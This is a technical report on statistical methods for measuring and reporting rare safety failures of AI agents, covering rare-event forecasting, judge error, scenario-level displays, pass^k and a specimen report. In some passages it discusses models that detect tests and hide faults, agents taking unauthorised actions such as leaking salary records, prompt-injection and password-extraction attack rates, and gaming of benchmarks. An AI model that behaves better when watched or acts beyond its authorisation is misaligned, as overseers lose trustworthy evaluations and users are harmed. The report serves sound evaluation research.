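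Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so outside testers can rarely use it on commercial models. The method is also harder to apply to long conversations and agents, because each episode's statistical weight is a product of one ratio per turn, and small mismatches multiply. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

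### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Importance sampling estimates the risk of requests that the evaluator already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be in a much larger deployment. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

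For each request in the test, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if no answer in the test was harmful, because a request with a probability of 0.1% is closer to causing a failure than one with a probability of 0.0001%. They converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line:

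ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 requests, for example, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score. To forecast the worst of n requests, the researchers extended the line to the score at which S is 1/n and converted that score back into a probability.

If the line stays straight, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests increases tenfold. The table shows a made-up case where the factor is 0.75. The first two rows would come from the test and the others from the forecast.

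| Number of requests | Typical highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, with 100,000 requests for each. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that the model would output one specific sentence containing the information, because they could calculate this without sampling any answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training. These models are all now far behind the best ones.

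The forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They were within a factor of ten of the correct probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms.

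In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests. They counted a request as successful whenever the answer contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment of up to 500,000 requests would contain the target sentence. This chance could be high even when no single request was very risky, because small risks add up over many requests. Forecasts from tests of 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

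Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user messages to chatbots, all marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one set of messages, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 messages underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 by a factor of about 60.

They explain that the method fails when the tail curves upwards instead of following a straight line, or when the deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. In another experiment, users tried to extract a secret password from a model, and 0.32% of the requests were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 requests has an 87% chance of including none of these attacks, but a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. A line fitted only to the milder requests provides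 no information about the attacks.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its riskiest scores do follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. They caution that a model could lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no such leaks in the models they checked, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

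### A test on unseen wordings

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to predict risk on new requests. They randomly chose 30% of their 7,725 rewordings (25 for each of 309 requests) to represent the test and used the estimated probabilities to predict the worst of the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with a probability of harm no higher than τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

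1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions closely matched the results. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides of the split. On average, the test would include seven or eight of the 25 rewordings of each request, and the chance that it would include none of a given request's rewordings is about one in 7,500. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. To find out whether it works for new requests, the researchers would have to keep all 25 rewordings of some requests out of the test.

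This method also can't predict anything worse than the worst request in the test. Above that level F(τ) is 1, so the formula gives zero chance of a worse request, however many new requests there are. Jones and colleagues' line can extend beyond the test data, but only by assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the tail.

### Use that differs from the test

All these methods assume that the test resembles real use. If 10,000 clean episodes cover only ordinary office tasks, the 0.03% bound applies only to such tasks. If 1% of a deployment's episodes are of another kind, and 5% of those contain violations, they alone would produce an overall rate of 0.05%, or 500 violations a day at a million daily episodes. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and deployment requests, and hoped that past requests would often resemble future ones. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the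 test in their password experiment from only the mildest attacks, the squared error of the forecast rose from about 3 to 14.

### Dependent episodes

The rule of three also assumes that episodes are independent. The example evaluation from the first section has 200 scenarios with 50 episodes each. If each scenario either always or never produces a violation, a test with no violations provides only 200 independent results. The upper bound is then about 3/200, or 1.5%, which would allow 15,000 violations a day instead of 300. With a correlation of 0.1 between episodes of the same scenario, the 10,000 episodes are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.18%.

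*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates limits on the chance that an agent will complete a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits do not check, and that different assumptions can produce substantially different limits.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A model that can detect tests may behave better in them, and Navaie warns that an advanced model might hide its faults. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, and it correctly identifies 90% of test episodes. Its misbehaviour rate in the test would be a tenth of its rate in real use, so 10,000 clean episodes would give an upper bound of 0.3% for real use, not 0.03%. If it identified 99.9% of test episodes, the bound would be 30%, and if it identified all of them, the test would provide no bound.

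Importance sampling is more efficient, but it still estimates how the original model would respond to the test's own prompts. If those prompts are recognisable as part of a test, the estimate will be precise only about the model's behaviour in tests, which may differ from its behaviour in deployment.

### Errors by the judge

A judge that makes few mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate of a rare rate. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.01%, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 0.1% of good episodes. In a million episodes, it would flag 100 violations and about 1,000 good episodes. About 91% of its flags would be false, and the measured rate would be 0.11%, eleven times the true one. Running more episodes would reduce the uncertainty around 0.11% but wouldn't correct the error.

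Smith and colleagues give the general formula, which doctors use to interpret screening tests:

share of flags that are true = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Here r is the true rate, s is the share of violations that the judge catches, and f is the share of good episodes that it wrongly flags. In their example, a baby named Casey tested positive for a disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. None of the 13,000 babies screened earlier had tested positive, but the 95% limits on the false-alarm rate still meant that Casey's chance of having the disorder was anywhere from 1.7% to 100%. Their own estimate was 5.3%, and follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

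An evaluator could subtract the judge's false flags, but would need to know how common they are. If people checked 10,000 good episodes and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 10, the exact confidence interval for its false-flag rate would be 0.05% to 0.18%. Subtracting a rate in that range from a measured rate of 0.11% gives anything from 0.06% to less than zero, so the evaluator could not tell whether the system had misbehaved at all.

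False flags distort estimates even more in importance sampling. In the earlier example, 99.99% of the original model's answers were harmless, but only 80% of the altered model's were, so harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.25. Wrongly flagging one harmless answer in a sample of 500 would add about 0.25 percentage points to the estimate, which is 25 times the true probability.

People can remove false flags by reviewing every flagged episode. This takes little work when flags are rare, since a test of 10,000 episodes in the example would produce only about 11. Violations that the judge misses are harder to deal with. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a judge misses half of all violations, a test of 10,000 episodes without a flag gives an upper bound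 of 0.06%, not 0.03%. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough misaligned system could cause harm in ways a judge does not detect.

Checking a sample of the unflagged episodes by hand helps only a little. If people read 1,000 of them and find no violations, then by the rule of three, the violation rate among unflagged episodes could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate in the example.

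## Report formats that show variation and rare severe failures

An evaluator who has run every scenario many times can publish much more than an average without running a single extra episode. The additional figures would reveal which of two patterns from an earlier section lies behind the 1.0% average in the example evaluation, which has 200 scenarios and 50 episodes of each:

- Scattered: every scenario has a true rate of 1%. By chance, 121 scenarios show no violations, 61 show one, 15 show two and 3 show three.
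- Concentrated: two scenarios produce a violation in every episode, and the other 198 never do.

### Standard deviation beside the confidence interval

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, sets out a reporting standard for language models that write software. It requires separate figures for quality (usually the average), stability (how much results differ between repeated runs) and estimation uncertainty. The default measure of stability is the standard deviation, and the measure of uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. Evaluators must also report the number of runs, the model version, the exact prompts and the resources used.

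Ortin demonstrated the standard on two models and the 164 programming problems of HumanEval.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 93.35% | 82.38% |
| Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| 95% confidence interval | 92.94% to 93.76% | 81.88% to 82.87% |
| Complete runs of the benchmark | 30 | 67 |

Readers who see both figures are less likely to mistake the interval for the spread. But each run here covers all 164 problems, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much success varies between problems.

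This choice of unit would be seriously misleading for the example evaluation, because a system that always fails at two kinds of work would look perfectly stable. A complete run is one episode of each of the 200 scenarios. In the scattered version, the misbehaviour rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. In the concentrated version, every run would contain exactly two violations, so the standard deviation would be zero.

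Ortin lets evaluators choose the unit of analysis, so they can follow the standard and still calculate the spread between scenarios. Ortin also recommends plotting the observed values whenever possible.

### Plots of scenario-level rates

The most direct display is a grid of 200 squares, one per scenario, with darker shades for more violations. The concentrated version would have two black squares and 198 white ones, and the scattered version would have 79 pale grey ones. In experiments by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, experts interpreted results more accurately when they saw individual outcomes as well as averages, although nobody appears to have tested this kind of grid.

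Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use a simpler display that sorts tasks into those an agent solved in every run, in some runs and in none. If scenarios are sorted by violations in the same way, the scattered version has 121 with violations in no runs and 79 with violations in some, while the concentrated version has 198 with violations in no runs and two with violations in every run. Readers can easily mistake "none" for "safe", but the 121 scenarios in the scattered version have the same 1% violation rate as the other 79. The "some" group includes any scenario with between one and 49 violations in 50 runs.

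A single curve can summarise results from hundreds of scenarios. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a curve called a performance profile for programs that learn to play video games. It shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored higher. They prefer it to a table of each game's average and standard deviation, which overwhelms readers when there are more than a few games.

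A curve showing the share of runs above each score needs an adjustment for safety tests. When each run scores 0 or 1, the curve between those scores is a flat line at the misbehaviour rate, which is 1.0% here. An evaluator has to plot scenario-level rates instead.

| Observed rate | Scenarios at or above it (scattered) | Scenarios at or above it (concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39.5% | 1% |
| 4% | 9% | 1% |
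| 6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 8% | 0% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 1% |

The area under each curve equals that system's average, which is 1.0% for both. The curves cross between 6% and 8%, so neither system is better at every level. Agarwal and colleagues found that such crossings are common on benchmarks with many tasks, which is one reason to report an average as well.

However, they warn that a curve of averages for each task is a biased estimate of the true curve. In the scattered version, the true curve would drop from 100% to zero at a rate of 1%, but the observed curve stretches to 6%. Their method for drawing uncertainty bands around the curve would not fix this, because it resamples each task's own runs, and a scenario with 50 clean episodes stays clean however often the evaluator resamples it.

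They also recommend comparing programs by the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. This would be dangerous in a safety report because it can leave out rare severe failures. In the example, it would be 0% for both versions. Patterson and colleagues object to it on similar grounds, because it omits the occasional catastrophic failures of some learning programs they tested.

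### Why the worst scenarios look worse than they are

Readers of a scenario-level report will look for the worst scenarios. In the scattered version, the worst 5% are ten scenarios with 23 violations in 500 episodes, an observed rate of 4.6%. Their true rate is 1%, the same as in every other scenario. The observed rate is higher because the evaluator selected these scenarios for their high violation counts, which were due to chance.

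Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that tasks with the same true success rate can have different observed rates after a limited number of attempts. These spurious differences grow as the number of episodes falls. With five episodes per scenario, the worst 5% of scenarios would appear to fail about 20% of the time. The same effect inflates conditional value at risk when evaluators calculate it from observed scenario-level rates.

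One remedy is to run the selected scenarios again and publish only the new results. In the scattered version, another 50 episodes of each would produce about five violations in 500, or 1%. In the concentrated version, the two bad scenarios would produce violations in all 100 of their new episodes. Pooling the old and new results would not work as well, because the scattered version would still show 28 violations in 1,000 episodes, or 2.8%.

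Reruns remove false alarms but don't find scenarios that the first round missed. A scenario with a true violation rate of 5% has a 28% chance of showing at most one violation in 50 episodes, and the evaluator would then probably not select it for a rerun.

The other remedy is a hierarchical model, which estimates how much the true rates differ between scenarios and moves each observed rate towards the average, further when the differences are smaller. In the scattered version, the number of violations per scenario has a variance of 0.49, about what chance alone would produce (50 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.495). The model therefore estimates a rate of about 1% for every scenario.

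If the scenarios differed moderately, the model would move the rates only part of the way toward the average. If true rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has an average of 1%, the estimate for a scenario with c violations in 50 episodes is (1 + c)/(100 + 50). Three violations give an estimate of 2.7% instead of the observed 6%, and none gives 0.7% instead of 0%.

This method needs no extra episodes, but it can hide a real problem if the assumed distribution is wrong. For a scenario with 50 violations in 50 episodes, the same formula gives an adjusted rate of 34%. A model fitted to the concentrated version would allow for extreme rates and leave that scenario near 100%. Evaluators should therefore print the raw counts beside the adjusted rates.

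Comparisons between models need the same care. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks. The average success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, with 69 tasks improving and 28 getting worse. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero on only 46 tasks, and about five would pass that test by chance if the training had made no difference. A list of all 28 apparent declines would probably include several that were due to chance.

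### The chance of any failure, and pass^k

A customer who runs many episodes may want to know the chance of at least one violation. If 100 episodes all repeat one randomly chosen scenario, that chance is 63% in the scattered version and 1% in the concentrated one. If each episode uses its own randomly chosen scenario, the chance is 63% in both versions. The report must therefore state whether the episodes repeat one scenario or mix many.

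An evaluator can estimate the chance for ten episodes of one scenario directly from the 50 available. If a scenario had c violations in n episodes, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k episodes that contain at least one violation:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from n. Averaging the formula over the scattered version's scenarios gives 9.6%, the correct figure for a steady 1%. The formula works only up to k = 50, so the figure for 100 episodes requires an assumption about the true rates. Treating each scenario's observed rate as its true rate would give 35% instead of 63%, because the 121 scenarios without a violation would be assigned a true rate of zero.

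Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down the success of prompt injection attacks by number of attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, the second figure would have passed 98% after only 20 attempts. Some attacks or situations in the test must therefore have been much harder than others, which the single-attempt figure does not show.

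Readers may confuse the chance of any failure with pass^k, a popular measure of agent reliability. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If "success" means an episode without a violation, the chance of at least one violation in k episodes is 1 − pass^k. But published pass^k figures usually count completed tasks as successes, so subtracting them from 100% would count harmless failures as violations and miss violations by agents that still completed the task.

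A model's rank can change a lot depending on the measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of tasks at least once, but only 17.60% in all 20 attempts (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, with 58.31%, and second on pass^20, with 46.89%. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts), the average and pass^3 (success in all three) side by side. Scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

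The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 shows how much an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. In one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had equal pass@3 and pass^3, so it either always or never succeeded at each task. The gap would be nearly useless for detecting rare violations, because an agent that commits a violation in 1% of episodes has a 97% chance of three clean episodes in a row.

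An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k only if runs of a task are independent. Even then, the formula fails for an average over different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average of 58.31% raised to the power 20 is about 0.002%, but its pass^20 is 46.89%, because the agent almost always succeeds at some tasks and rarely at others.

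Estimates of pass^k are also erratic when k is close to the number of attempts. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials. The standard estimate of pass^8 is then 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. An agent with a steady 80% success rate would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but a ninth success would raise it from 2.2% to 20%, and a tenth to 100%. Readers need the number of attempts to judge the estimate, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that papers too rarely report it.

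### Ranges for future batches

A prediction interval turns the violation rate into a range of counts a manager can plan for. At a steady rate of 1%, for example, the range is 4 to 17 violations in 1,000 episodes. The boulder contest supports this format, since people who saw prediction intervals judged single outcomes better than those who saw confidence intervals.

The accuracy of the range depends on the customer's work. The range is correct for both versions of the example if each episode is a random draw from the 200 tested scenarios. A customer of the concentrated version who works on only one scenario will have either no violations or 1,000. For customers whose work resembles the test but uses other scenarios, the average is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. They should expect between 3 and 36 violations on average, and chance would widen the range further.

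Patterson and colleagues recommend using tolerance intervals to show how much results vary between runs. These intervals contain a stated share of all outcomes with a stated level of confidence. The evaluator sorts the results, finds the percentiles that enclose the desired share, and moves them outwards to allow for the limited sample. As the sample grows, the interval approaches the true range for that share of outcomes rather than shrinking to zero width.

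For violations, only the upper limit matters. With 200 scenarios, the evaluator can use the fifth-highest count as the limit for 95% of scenarios. If more than 5% of all such scenarios would exceed some count, there is less than a 3% chance that four or fewer of the 200 would exceed it. In the scattered version, the evaluator could therefore report with 95% confidence that at least 95% of scenarios will have no more than two violations in 50 episodes.

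In the concentrated version, the same calculation gives a limit of zero. The two disastrous scenarios fall within the 5% that the limit leaves out, so the system looks better than the scattered one. A limit that covers 99% of scenarios would require at least 299 scenarios, and even then the limit would have to be the highest count observed. Tolerance limits work well for variation among ordinary deployments, but a report that uses them should also list every scenario beyond the limit.

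### Counts by severity

A single average count of violations gives a badly formatted file the same weight as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore chart the average number of violations per test run at low, medium and high severity, and separately by which rule the agent broke, for example by charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

Evaluators need a judge that can grade severity, and enough episodes for the worst grade to appear. Rabanser and colleagues had only 130 customer-service episodes per model. By the rule of three, finding no high-severity violations in 130 independent episodes would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%. A zero in the "high" row should always have this kind of upper bound beside it.

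The grades also depend on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between them, so a developer could make a report look better by reclassifying a few incidents. A short description of each high-severity violation makes this harder to hide and lets readers judge the violations for themselves.

### Frequencies and dot displays

Medical researchers have tested ways to make small risks easier to understand. *Beyond Fracture Probability* summarises findings that people understand statements such as "3 out of 100 people like you" more easily than percentages. It adds that arrays of 100 small figures, some coloured in, make readers less likely to ignore the size of the whole group. *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* also cites advantages of displays that show the affected cases as part of the whole.

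In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found medical data easier to understand as icons than as written frequencies. For a breast cancer example, the average difficulty rating was 3.0 with icons and 4.1 with written frequencies. People who saw icons were also more sensitive to differences in probability. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* extends this kind of result to judgments about gambling.

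Icon arrays and frequencies don't always work better than other formats. According to *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, a systematic review found that icon arrays and bar graphs both help and that neither is clearly better. One clinical study found that people had worse short-term recall of exact figures when they also saw icons. McCloy and colleagues' small experiments found no reliable benefit from frequencies over percentages.

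A safety report should use the same denominator for all its rates. *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* lists "1 in X" as a format with pitfalls. In that format, Gray Swan's cheating rates would be 1 in 125 for the safer model and about 1 in 24 for the other, so the smaller risk would have the larger number. Writing the rates as "8 in 1,000" and "41 in 1,000" avoids this problem.

The unit matters even more, because an array with one red figure in 100 could mean one episode, one scenario or one customer in 100, and would look the same for both versions of the example. An array is also impractical for rare disasters, since it needs 10,000 figures to show one failure at a rate of 0.01%.

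Dots can represent whole batches of episodes instead. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, Kale, Nguyen and colleagues mention studies that used quantile dotplots to help people decide when to leave for a bus. Each dot stands for an equally likely outcome. For a batch of 1,000 episodes with a steady 1% violation rate, a plot with 20 dots would run from 4 violations to 17. A manager whose staff can handle 12 violations would count four dots above that number, so the risk of exceeding it is about one in five.

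### A specimen report

The following page describes an imaginary office agent that sometimes takes actions its user has not authorised. The severity counts and the incident are invented, and the reruns show typical results.

| Item | Violations scattered | Violations in two scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | About 1 episode in 100 has a violation, with no sign that the type of work matters. | Two of 200 scenarios had a violation every time. The others had none in 50 episodes each. |
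| Test | 200 scenarios, 50 episodes of each | 200 scenarios, 50 episodes of each |
| Average rate (95% confidence interval for similar scenarios) | 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) | 1.0% (0.3% to 3.6%) |
| Scenarios by number of violations | 121 with none, 61 with one, 15 with two, 3 with three | 198 with none, 2 with fifty |
| Ten worst scenarios, first test | 23 violations in 500 episodes | 100 in 500, all in two scenarios |
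| Same ten scenarios, new episodes | 5 in 500 | 100 in 500, all in the same two |
| Chance of any violation in 1, 10 and 100 episodes of one scenario | 1%, 9.6%, 63% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Expected violations in 1,000 episodes of mixed work (95% prediction interval) | 4 to 17 | 4 to 17 |
| Severity | 80 low, 19 medium, 1 high | 80 low, 19 medium, 1 high |
| Worst incident | Sent salary records to an outside address | Sent salary records to an outside address |
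| Judge | Staff confirmed all 100 violations and found none in 1,000 unflagged episodes | Staff confirmed all 100 violations and found none in 1,000 unflagged episodes |

The figures for 100 episodes assume that every scenario has the same failure rate in the scattered version, and that each scenario either always fails or never fails in the concentrated one. The page leaves out the tolerance limit, which would make the concentrated version look safer.

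A page like this risks giving readers too many numbers, because people often focus on the average and ignore the uncertainty around it. Kale and colleagues warn that displays which mark the two separately can encourage this. The specimen therefore states the main pattern in its first sentence, so that hurried readers can find it without interpreting a chart. The full list of counts can go in a data file for specialists.

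### Costs and comparisons between models

Most of these formats cost nothing extra once the evaluator has repeated each scenario. If an episode costs a dollar, the example evaluation costs $10,000, and rerunning the ten worst scenarios adds $500. It is harder to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on more scenarios or more repeats. Evaluators who mainly want to rank models may object that spending it on repeats instead of new scenarios makes the average less precise.

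| Use of 10,000 episodes | Standard error of the average if ρ is 0.1 (percentage points) | What it shows about single scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scenarios, once each | 0.10 | Nothing about variation between repeats |
| 2,000 scenarios, five times each | 0.12 | Which ones fail almost every time |
| 200 scenarios, 50 times each | 0.24 | Rough rates, down to a few per cent |

Running each scenario five times instead of 50 loses little precision and would reveal the two scenarios in the concentrated version just as well. However, it requires writing 2,000 scenarios.

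To limit the cost of repeated runs, Ortin proposes adaptive sampling, in which the evaluator starts with a minimum number of runs and adds more until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. This saves money when results are steady, but it works poorly for rare failures. With a target width of 10 percentage points, one of Ortin's examples, sampling could stop after 35 episodes of a scenario without a failure, even though the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

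### Leaks and gaming

Detailed results can reveal the contents of a private test such as Gray Swan's. A developer who knew which two scenarios caused all the violations could train the model to pass those two without changing how it behaves in similar work. To reduce this risk, evaluators can identify each scenario only by an anonymous number and its type of task when they publish violation counts. Customers lose some detail, but they can still see whether the failures happened in tasks like their own.

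Rabanser and colleagues propose benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, for example by renaming data fields or making tools fail at random. Evaluators could then release old scenarios with their full results and test the next model on new ones. Scores from different versions are harder to compare, so it would help to keep a private set of scenarios unchanged from year to year.

A developer can also make a report look better by adding easy scenarios, which lowers the share of scenarios with any violation, or by choosing a k or severity threshold that hides the worst results. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

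Reporting only the best of several results can make a system look better than it is, even when nobody intends to cheat. Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which researchers tried many settings of a learning program and reported the best. About 96% of the experiments overstated how well that setting performed. If a company tests ten versions of an agent for 1,000 episodes each and all have a true failure rate of 1%, the best will typically show a rate of a little over 0.5%. The remedy is again a fresh test of the chosen version. Evaluators should also fix the format, the thresholds and the values of k before they see any results.

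### Formats for different decisions

A regulator who oversees millions of episodes needs the average with its confidence interval, failure counts by severity with upper bounds, and results from rerunning the worst scenarios. A prediction interval for a single customer adds little at that scale.

A company deciding whether to install an agent should look first at the scenarios closest to its own work. If that work resembles the two bad scenarios, the 1.0% average is irrelevant. Otherwise, managers can use a prediction interval for a month's episodes to estimate how many incidents their staff will have to handle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum standards for consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to full use.

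They also argue that the standards should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The company can plan around the number of errors its reviewers must catch. If the agent acts alone, the company needs severity counts and the chance of any failure, because nobody will stop the agent before it does damage.

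An individual user has the least time and usually no way to run tests. A sentence such as "In 10 of 1,000 test episodes like yours, the agent did something its user had not authorised" and a description of the worst incident are probably enough. If the evaluator tested nothing like the user's task, the report should state that instead of giving the overall average.
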